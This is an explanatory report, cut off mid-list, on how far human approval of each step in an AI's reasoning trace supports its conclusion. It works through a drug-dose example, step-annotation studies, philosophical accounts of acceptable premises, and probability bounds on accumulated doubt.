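# Human approval of AI reasoning steps and the truth of the conclusions

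## What it means to approve a step of reasoning

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought or a reasoning trace. It is usually a series of short claims, called steps, which a person can judge one at a time instead of taking the answer on trust. The hope is that if a competent person has approved every step, the conclusion should be true. Whether it is true depends on what exactly the person approved and how often people accept false premises and bad inferences.

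A premise is a claim the reasoning starts from rather than derives. An inference is a move from earlier claims to a new one. The evaluator is the person who judges whether a step is acceptable. Approving a step means judging it acceptable, and that judgment may be mistaken.

### Five steps about a tablet

Suppose a doctor asks an AI whether a patient is taking a safe amount of some drug, and the AI writes:

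1. Each tablet holds 50 mg.
2. The patient takes two tablets a day.
3. So the patient takes 100 mg a day.
4. This patient's safe limit is 150 mg a day.
5. So the dose is within the limit.

Steps 1, 2 and 4 are premises, and the AI infers steps 3 and 5. A pharmacist acts as evaluator and approves all five steps of the argument that the dose is fine. But this patient has kidney disease, which lowers the limit to 80 mg, so step 4 is false and the patient takes 20 mg a day too much.

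Nothing went wrong in the logic. If the three premises were true, the conclusion would have to be true as well, and an argument with that property is valid. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* has a sillier case: if all toasters are made of gold, and everything made of gold is a time-travel device, then all toasters are time-travel devices. That argument is valid too. A valid argument whose premises are all true is sound, and a sound argument always has a true conclusion. (Most logicians tie validity to the form of an argument alone, so a purist would add "twice 50 is 100" and "100 is less than 150" to the premises. It makes no difference to the patient.)

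Stanford University's *Validity and Invalidity, Soundness and Unsoundness*, a teaching page, describes a successful deductive argument in terms of acceptance: anyone who accepts the premises must accept the conclusion. That binds the pharmacist, who has accepted steps 1, 2 and 4 and cannot reasonably balk at step 5. It does not bind the patient's kidneys. (Philosophers dispute whether a good premise has to be true or only acceptable.)

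A false approval is approval of a step that is false or does not follow, such as the pharmacist's approval of step 4. The error can be a false premise or a bad inference. If the AI had written in step 3 that two tablets make 75 mg, and the pharmacist had approved it, that would also be a false approval.

If the kidney disease were milder and the true limit were 120 mg, step 4 would still be false, because it puts the limit at 150 mg. But the patient's dose of 100 mg would be within the true limit.

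| This patient's true limit | Step 4 (the limit is 150 mg) | Step 5 (the dose is within the limit) | The argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 mg | true | true | valid and sound |
| 120 mg | false | true | valid, not sound |
| 80 mg | false | false | valid, not sound |

The five lines on the page are the same in every row, so a pharmacist who goes by the page alone will approve all five each time. Approved steps can therefore lead to a false conclusion. The middle row shows that a false step does not refute a conclusion, which people forget more easily. Step 4 is true only if the limit is exactly 150 mg, while step 5 is true for any limit of 100 mg or more, so the AI claimed more than it needed. Someone who catches the error has removed this argument's support for the conclusion but has not yet learned anything about whether the conclusion is true.

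*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had experts check entire AI-written proofs and separate fatal errors, which invalidate the overall argument, from recoverable ones, which a small correction would fix. By this standard, the error in step 4 is recoverable if the true limit is 120 mg, because the argument still works with 120 in place of 150, but it is fatal if the true limit is 80 mg.

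When a proof fails, sometimes nobody knows whether its conclusion is true or false. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model had produced, and a day later it withdrew three of them. *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (Infobae, 2026) attributes the withdrawal to a sign error that invalidated a central argument and a construction on which two derived papers relied. The error leaves those results without a proof but does not show that they are false.

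Right answers with wrong steps behind them are not rare, either. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, a survey of the field, cite a test set on which the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning reached 51.8% for olympiad-level problems. According to *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), a guide for researchers, these flaws matter even when the answer is right, because people also use reasoning traces for teaching, debugging and steering software that acts, where a single wrong step can do damage later. If the doctor copies "limit 150 mg" into the patient's file when the true limit is 120 mg, a colleague who later raises the dose to 140 mg will exceed the safe limit without knowing it.

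### Three questions about one step

An evaluator who is asked to approve a step may be judging whether it is relevant to the problem, whether the facts support it, or whether it follows from the earlier steps. The pharmacist can't judge whether step 1 follows from earlier steps, because there are none. Step 5 introduces no new fact to look up, so the pharmacist needs to check the inference.

Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024), in *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, put these questions to people separately, and their labelling scheme is an early, explicit version of the division. The main part of their dataset contains 1,002 answers (3,360 steps) that three language models wrote to 704 questions. An annotator first decides whether each step is relevant, meaning that its information might help answer the question. An irrelevant step does not count against the chain. The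 annotator then sorts the step by type. An attribution step brings in knowledge that needs checking against an outside source. A logic step only infers something from the question or from previous steps. Some steps do both.

Annotators compare an attribution step with up to three Wikipedia paragraphs and judge whether a paragraph fully supports the claim, partially supports it, contradicts it, or leaves it unsupported. For a logic step, they judge only the inference and assume that all the stated facts are correct. Jacovi and colleagues illustrate this rule with a chain of reasoning that gives the population of Texas as 39.53 million and that of California as 39.24 million, and concludes that Texas has more people. The figure for Texas is wrong, but annotators must label the inference correct because the conclusion follows from the two figures. Step 5 of the tablet argument would get the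 same label whether or not the patient has kidney disease.

Checking a step's logic separately from its facts is harder than it looks. Jacovi and colleagues made these independent tasks for annotators because thinking about one tends to interfere with thinking about the other. Their wording is also a little imprecise. They formally define a logic step as correct if a reader can infer it from the previous steps, but they asked annotators whether the inference was "consistent with the previous steps", which is a weaker requirement if taken literally. For example, the claim that the patient owns a bicycle is consistent with everything in the tablet argument, but can't be inferred from it. The answer options did refer to a correct or incorrect inference, however, so most annotators probably understood what was meant.

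Judging relevance, logic and attribution separately showed that the problems were mostly with the facts, which a single yes or no per answer would have hidden. Annotators judged 98.6% of the steps relevant and 87.5% of the logic steps correct, but found full support for only 43.8% of the attribution steps. Of the whole answers, 77.3% contained a step without full support and 18.5% contained a logical error. The models were GPT-3 and its contemporaries, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems.

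A step labeled "unsupported" can still be true. When Jacovi and colleagues examined 40 unsupported steps, 19 were false and 21 were true. The true ones had been labeled unsupported because the retrieved paragraphs missed the point or because the reader needed further knowledge to connect them with the claim. The label describes how a claim relates to a particular source, so a step labeled "supported" can also be false. Suppose the pharmacist looks up step 4 in a handbook that gives 150 mg as the limit for adults. The handbook is right about adults in general, but it seems to support a false claim about this patient.

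Five annotators labelled each item, and they often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, was 0.49 for attribution and 0.46 for logic. The researchers moved 18% of the answers into a separate set because they contained at least one step on which no three of the five annotators chose the same label.

Later schemes divide the criteria somewhat differently. Lee and Hockenmaier sort those in the literature into four groups. A step has groundedness if it is true according to the question and the retrieved evidence, and validity if it contains no error of inference or calculation (a looser use of the word than the logicians'). It has coherence if the earlier steps have prepared the reader for it, and utility if it helps towards the correct answer. Lee and Hockenmaier note that many researchers, including Jacovi's group, treat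 coherence as a kind of validity. The tablets example shows how the two differ. Without step 3, step 5 still follows from the remaining steps, but the reader has to work out the daily dose unaided.

*Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (2026), which labels factual errors in medical reasoning, does not count an inference from a false premise as a factual error if the inference is valid and the step does not itself assert something false. A step that repeats an earlier falsehood counts as another error. The verdict on step 5 could therefore depend on its phrasing. "If the limit is 150 mg, the dose is within it" passes, but "The limit is 150 mg, so the dose is within it" fails because it asserts the false limit. "Follows from the earlier steps" is also ambiguous, because a step may follow from all the premises together but not from the ones its writer cited. Ansari and Liza (2026) test for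 this difference by machine in *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References*.

Other schemes combine all judgments about a step into one label. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) asked people to mark each step of a mathematical solution as positive, negative or neutral. Positive meant "correct and reasonable", negative meant incorrect or unreasonable, and neutral covered ambiguous cases, such as a step that is technically valid but a poor idea. This method is quick and may be enough for school mathematics. But a reader couldn't tell from a "positive" on step 4 whether the evaluator had looked up the limit or had merely thought the step sounded sensible.

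### Where people judge AI reasoning

People's judgements of individual reasoning steps are used to train AI models, to evaluate them and to review research. Lightman and colleagues collected 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions and trained a model to predict them. This is the central part of process supervision, which trains an AI on verdicts about its separate steps. Kong and colleagues used about 2,000 expert annotations of proofs to train an automatic verifier, and published another 888 annotated proofs to test how well AI models judge validity. For *QEDBENCH* (2026), another evaluation of university-level proofs, 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours grading solutions and marking where the errors were, and a third expert settled disagreements between two graders. In research, people may give their verdict at the end of a partly automated process. The judges in *Ramanujan Challenge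 Results* (2026) had AI-written summaries of each submission, and also read the proofs and code in full before they decided.

Research is also where steps are hardest to check. A mathematician writing in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* imagines receiving a proof by post from a stranger, and expects to spend hours on every line before knowing whether to believe the result. OpenAI now has a model's 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a committee of five physicists wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before anyone else sees it. Some of the 722 manuscripts from October cannot be checked this way at all. A mathematician in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior colleague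 who could not make sense of the paper on one of his favourite problems, and an evaluator who cannot understand a paper cannot honestly judge its steps. The opposite danger is that a proof is wrong but well written. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, told Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* that bad mathematicians used to give themselves away by bad writing, and that AI "has broken that signal". He warned that people might accept incorrect AI arguments because they look rigorous.

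### From approval to certification

Suppose the doctor asks how confident the pharmacist is that this dose is safe, and why. To answer, the pharmacist would have to certify the conclusion, which means stating and justifying a level of confidence that it is true. A row of ticks does not establish that level. The pharmacist would need to know, among other things, how often limits taken from that handbook turn out to be wrong for patients like this one.

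To get from approval to certification, this report starts with the premises and how an evaluator's acceptance of the 150 mg limit relates to its truth. The second topic is how small doubts about several lines add up to doubt about the last. The size of those doubts depends on how well people judge single steps, and on whether a second or third pharmacist would have caught what the first one missed or would have trusted the same handbook. The next topic is what the five lines leave out, especially the kidney disease. Training comes before the remedies because an AI that learns from the pharmacist's approvals may write down different kinds of errors. The remedies include a second AI that looks for the false step, and checks that bypass the steps, such as measuring the drug in the patient's blood. The report ends with the level of confidence the approvals justify, which depends on all of these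 topics.

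## Accepted premises and true premises

The pharmacist accepted that the patient's safe limit was 150 mg, but this was false. Some philosophers would call the tablet argument a good argument that happened to have a false premise, and others would say it was never a good argument. The dispute matters for approval because a tick records acceptance. If good arguments need only accepted premises, a fully approved chain of reasoning is as good as it can be, but if they need true premises, approval is at most evidence that the reasoning is good.

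### Aristotle's starting points

In *Topics*, Aristotle sorts reasoning by its premises. In all proper reasoning, a further conclusion follows necessarily from the premises. A demonstration starts from premises that are true and "primary", meaning convincing in themselves, or from premises known through such truths. Dialectical reasoning starts from *endoxa*, opinions accepted by everyone, by most people, or by the wise (all of them, most of them, or the most famous). In *Posterior Analytics*, Aristotle says that a debate can start from either side of a question, but someone giving a demonstration lays down one side because it is true.

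A dose limit from a respected handbook is a fair modern example of an endoxon, since experts accept it. The tablet argument is therefore acceptable as dialectic by Aristotle's standards, but it fails as a demonstration. Aristotle also describes a geometer who draws the semicircles wrongly and so reasons from assumptions that belong to geometry but are neither true nor generally accepted. Mistakes in AI-written research mathematics will presumably be of this kind, because there is no general opinion about the lemmas of a new proof for an evaluator to rely on.

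The English translations differ on one word. The version above has opinions that are "generally accepted", while the one in King (2019), *Epistemic and pragmatic approaches to deduction in Aristotle*, has "acceptable premisses". A premise is accepted if people do in fact accept it, but whether it is acceptable may depend on whether they are justified in accepting it. Much of the modern dispute depends on this difference.

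### Hamblin's case for acceptance

The Australian philosopher C. L. Hamblin reopened the question in his book *Fallacies* (1970), where he compared three sets of criteria for judging arguments. He called them alethic (based on truth), epistemic (based on knowledge) and dialectical (based on acceptance). Course notes from McMaster University lay them out roughly like this:

| | Alethic | Epistemic | Dialectical |
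|---|---|---|---|
| Premises | true | known to be true | accepted |
| Inference | conclusion follows reasonably immediately | conclusion follows clearly | of an accepted kind |
| Unstated premises | of a kind one may omit | taken for granted | accepted as omissible |
| Conclusion, without the argument | no condition | in doubt | not accepted |

A premise needs to be more than true, because an audience can't use a truth it has no reason to believe. *Ralph Johnson*, another set of notes from McMaster University, gives the example of telling a medieval audience that the sun does not revolve around the earth. They would have understood this true claim, but it was useless as a premise. Requiring knowledge would be too strict, because, as Hamblin observed, people often have to reason from beliefs that fall short of it. In *Wittgenstein’s Influence On Hamblin’s Concept Of ‘Dialectical’* (2010),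 the Canadian philosopher Ralph Johnson quotes Hamblin's conclusion that an argument from accepted premises by an accepted inference is good in a sense "much more germane to the practical application of logical principles".

Hamblin expected logicians to accuse him of selling out. He answered that one purpose of argument is to convince. An argument meant to convince needs premises that the person it is aimed at accepts. Without them, even a valid argument will not convince that person.

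This is right about convincing, but the doctor wanted to know whether the dose was safe, and the AI could convince the pharmacist and still be wrong about that. Hamblin conceded that an argument's dialectical merits can differ from its alethic ones, which concern truth. According to the McMaster notes, he was describing how people do appraise arguments, not how they should. On that reading, his criterion is harmless but of little help to the doctor. If the pharmacist has approved every premise, the premises meet the criterion by definition, even if one of them is wrong about the patient's kidneys.

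Hamblin's other argument is harder to answer. Suppose the AI and the pharmacist disagree about the limit, and a logician steps in to settle it. In a passage quoted in *Four Critical Essays on Argumentation*, Hamblin argues that the logician can rule only on their own judgment. He calls truth and validity "onlookers' concepts" that presuppose a God's-eye view. In his view, a speaker who calls a claim true might as well say "I accept it".

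Accepting a premise doesn't make it true, even though people can compare it with the facts only by using their own judgement. Similarly, people can find out a temperature only with a thermometer or something else that responds to heat, but the temperature isn't necessarily whatever the thermometer shows. In *Truth and Argument Evaluation*, Bondy (2010) borrows Johnson's reply that the truth of a claim depends on what the claim is about, while the truth of "I accept it" depends on the speaker's commitments. The pharmacist can say "I accept this limit, but it may be wrong", which would make no sense if "it is true" meant only "I accept it".

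Slob (1999), in *But that simply isn't true; rethinking truth in argumentation*, makes a more troublesome version of Hamblin's point. People need good reasons before they can call a premise true, so the verdict "true" is itself the result of an argument and can't serve as an independent check on arguments. This seems correct about any particular verdict. But Slob also sees a problem with relying on acceptability alone, which is that what counts as reasonable depends on a person's perspective. In his example, it is perfectly reasonable for the Azande to believe in witchcraft, because it pervades their culture. If everyone shares a perspective, no one inside it has grounds to object. If a hospital's whole staff relied on the same outdated handbook, none of them would have grounds to criticize the 150 mg limit, and it would go on harming patients. Our lack of direct access to truth therefore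 shows that accepted premises are all anyone has to work with at a given moment, but not that acceptance is enough.

### Reasonable acceptance

People also accept claims for bad reasons. The pharmacist might have ticked step 4 just to finish before lunch. Trudy Govier, author of *A Practical Study of Argument*, a central textbook of informal logic (the study of real-life arguments), therefore requires premises that are reasonable for the audience to accept. *Trudy Govier and Premise Adequacy* (Allen, 2013) goes through her conditions. A premise passes if, for example, it is common knowledge, a good argument supports it, or it rests on suitable testimony or authority. An appeal to authority is suitable when a reliable expert has asserted the claim, the claim falls within that expert's field, the field is a genuine area of knowledge, and the experts in it agree. A premise fails if, among other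 things, it is too vague for anyone to tell what would count as evidence for it, or if only people who already accept the conclusion would accept it.

The handbook's limit passes the authority test for adults in general. Whether it was acceptable for this patient depends on the information available to the pharmacist. If the kidney disease was in the file, the pharmacist was careless to accept the limit, and step 4 fails Govier's criterion even though the pharmacist accepted it. If no one had diagnosed the disease, it was reasonable to accept step 4, so the step meets the criterion even though it was false.

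She thinks it should. She argues that if people ought to be convinced only by arguments with true premises, then in many times and places no argument ought to have convinced them. Allen finds this exaggerated. At most, there were topics on which people kept hearing arguments from false premises, and it is not absurd to say that those arguments should not have convinced them. The people who were convinced may still have been blameless, because they had every reason to think the premises were true.

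Govier objects on practical grounds that "use true premises" gives an evaluator no guidance. Allen replies that a definition of a good argument doesn't have to include a test for whether an argument meets it. Govier first requires acceptable premises and then explains in a separate chapter how to recognise them. Someone who requires true premises can likewise add an account of evidence. Govier also argues that scientists of past ages reasoned responsibly from beliefs we now think false, and that it would be unreasonable to say none of their arguments was ever cogent. Allen distinguishes a good argument, which must have true premises, from one that is good *relative to an audience*, which must have premises that the audience is justified in accepting as true. Those scientists had many arguments of the second kind.

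Allen illustrates the distinction between accepted and true premises with a murder case. In 1959 a Canadian jury found Steven Truscott guilty of murdering Lynne Harper. Allen reconstructs the prosecution's argument as follows: if Harper died between 7 and 8 p.m., Truscott must have killed her; she did die between 7 and 8; so he killed her. The argument is valid, and the jury could reasonably accept the time of death on the evidence it had. In 2007 the Ontario Court of Appeal quashed the conviction, holding that new evidence could have given the jury a reasonable doubt about that time.

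On Govier's account, the premise was acceptable in 1959 but would not have been with the later evidence. Allen agrees but adds that if Harper died after 8, the prosecution's argument never proved anything, however reasonable the jurors were. The later evidence cast doubt on the time of death without establishing it, so the premise may have been true. Allen also thinks a false premise can't even count in favour of a conclusion. If X's fingerprints are not on the weapon, the claim that they are does not support the claim that X is the killer. He admits he can defend this intuition only with examples, but it fits what the doctor needs, because the dose is no safer if the pharmacist's mistake was excusable.

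### Truth as the aim

Johnson co-wrote a textbook that judged premises by their acceptability, but later came to think he had been wrong to leave out truth. In *The Problem Of Truth For Theories Of Argument* (1998), he argues that theorists who drop the requirement that premises be true still rely on truth elsewhere. They call two premises inconsistent when they can't both be true, and they call a premise relevant when its truth would bear on the truth of the conclusion. They also warn against the fallacy of popularity, which is treating a claim as true just because many people believe it. Johnson notes that if "true" is replaced with "acceptable" in that warning, the fallacy disappears, at least on some accounts of acceptability.

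This shows that we need the concept of truth to explain what makes an argument good. It doesn't settle whether every premise has to be true, and Johnson called his own case "radically incomplete" because he had not answered the objections he listed. One objection involves an appeal to help heal the earth, which opens by saying that all major cities welcomed 1998 with parties and fireworks. If Tokyo and Madrid did not, the premise is false, but a sensible reader wouldn't reject the appeal because of it. Changing "all" to "nearly all" would make the premise true without weakening the argument. So a defender of the truth requirement can allow for such cases if somebody corrects the premise.

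By 2000, Johnson required premises to be both true and rationally acceptable. This led to what he called the Integration Problem, since a premise can be true but unacceptable, or acceptable but false. Bondy's solution is to leave truth off the list of things to check, though he takes the purpose of an argument to be rational persuasion that its conclusion is true. Anyone who objects that a premise is false needs a reason for saying so, and if there is a good reason, the premise is no longer acceptable. An evaluator told to approve only true premises will therefore work in the same way as one told to approve only premises that they have good reason to think true.

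As advice to evaluators, this seems right. But Bondy goes further and says that whether a premise is true makes no difference to its adequacy. He accepts the odd result that people can rationally accept contradictory premises if exposing the contradiction would take a great deal of work. A proof as long as the one OpenAI's model wrote about Yang–Mills theory is long enough to contain such a contradiction. In standard logic, anything follows from contradictory premises, so a proof that relied on them would give its theorem no support, even though the physicists who had approved it might have done nothing wrong.

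Another reason to distinguish truth from reasonable acceptance is that researchers can measure how often reasonable evaluators accept falsehoods, which makes sense only if the two can differ. When Jacovi's group checked whether steps labeled "unsupported" were in fact false, they were comparing the labels with the truth of the steps. Their check was also fallible, but it gave them information about the labels that they could not have gotten from the labels alone.

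The most defensible position is therefore close to Bondy's, but keeps Allen's distinction. The evaluator wants true premises, and can test a premise by checking whether there are good reasons to accept it. A premise that passes this test may still be false, in which case the argument has failed to establish its conclusion, even if nobody finds out.

### What people would accept without their limits

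One possible way to close the gap between accepted premises and true ones is to improve the conditions under which people accept them. Pragma-dialectics, a school of argumentation theory, has ten rules for discussions aimed at agreement, and its members often imply that a discussion that follows them will arrive at well-founded views in the long run. Botting (2010), in *A Pragma-Dialectical Default on the Question of Truth*, thinks they are right only under certain conditions, one being that the rules are understood as a theory of criticism.

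Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell go further in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019). The simplest approach to AI alignment, the task of getting AI systems to do reliably what people want, is to ask people questions and train the AI on their answers. But those answers are often poor, because people have biases and lack specialist knowledge, such as the medicine and law needed to tell whether an injury was malpractice. Some questions, like how to design the best transit system, also take more thought than a person can give them. Irving and Askell nevertheless believe that these questions have a right answer. They ask us to imagine that someone has helpfully pointed out the person's biases, and that the person has all the world's knowledge available and can think for as long as they like. Alignment could then be defined by "the answer they give then, after these limitations have been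 removed".

They call this reflective equilibrium. The term is better known from the philosopher John Rawls, who used it for a state in which a person's general principles and particular judgements have been adjusted to fit each other. Irving and Askell's version requires much more, and is a third kind of acceptance, alongside the pharmacist's actual tick and a tick given for good reasons.

A pharmacist with all the knowledge in the world would know about the kidney disease and reject the 150 mg limit. Acceptance matches truth here only because nobody can know a falsehood, so unlimited knowledge includes the patient's true limit. A pharmacist with endless time and perfect fairness of mind, but only the handbook and an incomplete file, would still approve step 4. "All the knowledge in the world" could also mean only what somebody somewhere knows, in which case it wouldn't help if no one had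 diagnosed the disease. For facts like these, the imaginary evaluator is reliable to the extent that we imagine the evaluator being given the facts, which illustrates Johnson's claim that accounts of acceptability implicitly rely on truth.

Irving and Askell were trying to define what people want, not proposing that endorsement creates facts. They distinguish what humans consider good from what might be good in some objective sense, but they also point out that the questions put to people mix facts with values. For example, an AI trained to say "better" things might learn to say that rain falls from clouds, that rain is good for plants and that many people dislike rain. Whether endorsement could make an answer right therefore has to be decided for each claim, and sometimes for each part of a claim.

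### Which claims endorsement could make right

Step 4 combines fact and judgement. Suppose that with this kidney disease, one patient in a thousand suffers serious harm at 80 mg a day, and one in two hundred at 100 mg. Those rates are facts, and nobody's endorsement, however well informed, will change them. Calling 80 mg the "safe" limit adds a judgement about how much risk is too much. If the drug relieves severe pain, a patient who understood all this might prefer to take 100 mg. That considered preference would plausibly make it right to say that the risk is worth taking *for this patient*. The pharmacist's endorsement would not, because the patient is the one in pain.

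Local rules are another candidate. In the trust game, which economists use to study cooperation, an investor gives money to a trustee, who decides how much to return. Irving and Askell imagine a community where the correct amount to return is at least half. Someone could learn this rule by asking earlier players how much the trustee *should* return, but not by asking how much most trustees do return. The answer may differ in another community. The players' endorsement seems to be part of what makes the rule correct. An evaluator from elsewhere who approves the step "the trustee should return half" is only estimating what the players endorse.

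Moral claims are disputed, and an account of approval won't settle the dispute. For Bondy, the statement that someone ought to do something is true if it correctly describes an obligation they have, and whatever generates obligations makes it true. Endorsement can therefore make a moral claim true if people's considered endorsement generates obligations. If obligations exist regardless of what anyone thinks, endorsement is evidence about them, as the handbook is evidence about the drug.

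It is also unclear whose endorsement would count. *Societal and technological progress* rejects the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the assumption that rational people would agree on a single ethics if they talked for long enough. It argues partly that we learn widely shared principles and local ones together while growing up, and can't tell by introspection which are which. Irving and Askell also expect people and cultures to keep disagreeing about what is good, even at reflective equilibrium. They suggest that an AI that notices such a disagreement should choose an action that is reasonable whoever is right, or wait while people deliberate. Waiting is not always safe (they mention a driver whose brakes have failed), and for a patient in pain it means getting no painkiller in the meantime.

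Even where ideal endorsement would make a claim right, no one has ever observed such endorsement. The patient who agrees to 100 mg after ten minutes with a leaflet gives only weak evidence of what they would say with full knowledge and unlimited time, and the pharmacist's guess at the patient's wishes is weaker evidence still. There may not even be a definite ideal answer, and Irving and Askell doubt that reflective equilibrium is well defined for actual humans. They quote the economist Robert Sugden's warning against picturing a person as a perfectly rational being inside an error-prone shell. They would try to approximate the ideal answer through debate between two AI systems, though they say debate could amplify an evaluator's weaknesses as well as strengths.

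## How doubt about the steps adds up in the conclusion

Even a careful pharmacist will sometimes approve a false premise, so some doubt remains about every approved step. The doctor wants to know how doubtful that makes the conclusion. Bayes' rule gives the doubt about a single approved step, and a short theorem uses the doubts about all the steps to set an upper limit on the doubt about the conclusion.

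### What one approval is worth

Suppose that 98% of the steps an AI writes about drug doses are correct, and that the pharmacist approves 95% of the correct steps and 30% of the wrong ones. (These figures are illustrative, not measured.) Out of 10,000 steps, 9,800 are correct and the pharmacist approves 9,310 of them. Another 200 are wrong and the pharmacist approves 60. So 60 of the 9,370 approved steps are wrong, which is about 0.64%. Bayes' rule puts this in one line, with the bar meaning "given that":

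P(wrong | approved) = (0.02 × 0.30) / (0.02 × 0.30 + 0.98 × 0.95) ≈ 0.0064

This low figure is due more to the AI's accuracy than to the pharmacist's checking. Only 2% of the steps were wrong to begin with. Among approved steps, the share was about a third of that, because the pharmacist is about a third as likely to approve a wrong step as a correct one. If only 90% of the steps had been correct, a step approved by the same pharmacist would have had a 3.4% chance of being wrong. The doctor therefore needs the AI's error rate on questions of this kind, as well as the pharmacist's record, to know how far to trust an approved step.

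A premise is wrong here if it is false, but an inferred step is wrong only if it doesn't follow from the steps before it. Otherwise the false limit in step 4 would count twice, once by itself and once through step 5. By approving step 5, the pharmacist agreed only that it follows from steps 3 and 4, so the doctor can't conclude from that approval alone that the dose has a 0.64% chance of being over the limit. The doctor also has to add any doubt about the earlier steps.

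### The sum of the uncertainties

The uncertainty of a claim is the probability that it is false. In 1966 the philosopher Patrick Suppes established a limit on how much uncertainty a valid argument can pass on to its conclusion, and Ernest Adams built a logic of uncertain premises around it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) states the theorem, the uncertainty of the conclusion C cannot exceed the sum of the uncertainties of the premises A₁ to Aₙ:

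U(C) ≤ U(A₁) + U(A₂) + … + U(Aₙ)

If the conclusion of a valid argument is false, at least one premise must be false. The probability that the conclusion is false therefore can't exceed the probability that at least one premise is false. That probability can't exceed the sum of the premises' separate probabilities of being false, because the sum counts each case with a false premise at least once.

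Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, uses a matchbox to show how doubt about premises adds up. The box is 1 unit long, and two broken matches measure 0.9 and 0.8. Laid lengthwise in the box, the matches must overlap by at least 0.7. Likewise, if one premise is 90% likely and another is 80% likely, the probability that both are true is at least 70%. A conclusion that follows from two premises, each 99% likely, is at least 98% likely.

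An invalid argument gives no such guarantee. Edgington imagines someone who is 90% sure that Mary will get a higher mark than John in a test, and 80% sure that John will get a higher mark than Sue. That person has to be at least 70% sure that Mary will get a higher mark than Sue. But if they are 90% sure that Mary will beat John at tennis and 80% sure that John will beat Sue, they can have any level of confidence that Mary will beat Sue, because Sue might beat Mary even if both predictions come true.

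### Doubtful inferences

AI systems often write arguments that aren't valid as they stand. Suppose the AI had written, "The patient has taken this dose for a year without harm, so the dose is safe." The conclusion doesn't follow, because harm can build up slowly. It does follow if we add the premise "If the patient has taken this dose for a year without harm, it is safe." Doubt about the inference then becomes doubt about a premise, and the theorem applies.

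Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, give a method for judging arguments that a system is safe. When the reasons strongly suggest a claim but don't imply it, they assume that something is missing and prefer to mark the gap in the argument. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), an earlier manifesto for the method, likewise treats an informal safety argument as an approximation to a valid proof.

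The new premise about the patient is false only if the patient has had a year without harm and the dose is unsafe. If the pharmacist thinks that 10% of patients who have had a harmless year are on an unsafe dose, the premise's uncertainty is at most 10%. Suppose the pharmacist is also only 90% sure that the year was harmless. The two uncertainties add up to at most 20%, so the pharmacist can be at least 80% confident that the dose is safe. Multiplying 90% by 90% gives a slightly higher minimum of 81%, because the 10% risk of a bad inference applies only if the year was harmless.

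Kyburg (2013), in *Uncertain Inferences and Uncertain Conclusions*, shows that in principle all the uncertainty in an argument can move into its premises this way. He doesn't think people should always do it, because they don't argue like that and the calculations can take a lot of computation. An evaluator also has to put a number on the added premise, and the pharmacist may have no evidence for that premise except the feeling that made the inference look good in the first place.

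### Twenty approved steps

Each premise in a chain now contributes only the doubt about its truth, and each inferred step only the doubt about the inference. If the chain has twenty approved steps, each with an uncertainty of 0.64%, the conclusion's uncertainty is at most their sum, 12.8%. If the errors are independent, meaning that an error in one step doesn't change the chance of an error in another, the chance that at least one step is wrong is 1 − (1 − 0.0064)²⁰, or about 12.1%. Without the pharmacist, these figures would have been 40% and 33%.

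| Approved steps | Upper limit on the conclusion's uncertainty | Chance of at least one wrong step, if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| 20 | 12.8% | 12.1% |
| 50 | 32.0% | 27.5% |
| 100 | 64.0% | 47.4% |
| 200 | 100% (no guarantee) | 72.3% |

With 157 or more steps, the sum is more than 100% and guarantees nothing. Adams and Levine's *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences* gives the general rule that if each premise has uncertainty ε, the guarantee is lost at about 1/ε premises, unless the argument doesn't need all of them. At ten steps a page, OpenAI's 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory would have over 11,000 steps. To keep the sum below 5%, the physicists checking it would need to reduce the average doubt per step to roughly one in 230,000.

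The conclusion's uncertainty reaches the limit of 12.8% only if no two steps are ever wrong together and every error makes the conclusion false. The first condition is needed because the sum counts a case with two errors twice. The second fails in the tablet argument when the patient's true limit is 120 mg, because step 4 is then false but the dose is still safe. A more extreme example is a clumsy twenty-step argument that 17 is prime. Its steps' uncertainties might also add up to 12.8%, but nobody should be that unsure whether 17 is prime. The theorem limits the doubt that remains when the argument is all we have to go on, and we often know other things.

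Adams and Levine also proved that the theorem's upper bound can't be lowered without more information. If the premises are consistent and the argument needs every one of them, some assignment of probabilities makes the conclusion's uncertainty equal to the sum of the premises' uncertainties. At the other extreme, if the twenty steps were either all right or all wrong together, the chance of an error anywhere in the chain would be 0.64%. For twenty steps, assuming independence gives a result close to the worst case rather than midway between these extremes.

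When the doctor applies the theorem to the pharmacist's ticks, the doubt about each step has to take all twenty ticks into account. The 0.64% takes into account only the tick on that step. Suppose one pharmacist in ten ticks everything without reading it, while the other nine are slightly stricter than before, so that on average pharmacists still approve 95% of correct steps and 30% of wrong ones. The strict ones approve all twenty steps of a chain only 23% of the time, so a full row of ticks raises the chance that this pharmacist didn't read the steps from 10% to 32%. The doubt about each step rises to 0.97% and the sum to 19.4%. Even if the errors in the AI's steps are independent, the chance that at least one step is wrong is now 16.9%. That is within the theorem's limit of 19.4%, but above the 12.8% the doctor got by adding up doubts of 0.64%.

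### Premises an argument can spare

The simple sum is often needlessly pessimistic because it counts doubts about premises the conclusion hardly depends on. The Stanford Encyclopedia has an example with four premises, *p*, *q*, *r* and *s*, and the conclusion "*p*, and also *q* or *r*". The letters could stand for these claims:

- *p*: The patient takes 100 mg a day (uncertainty 1/11).
- *q*: The patient has taken this dose before without harm (2/11).
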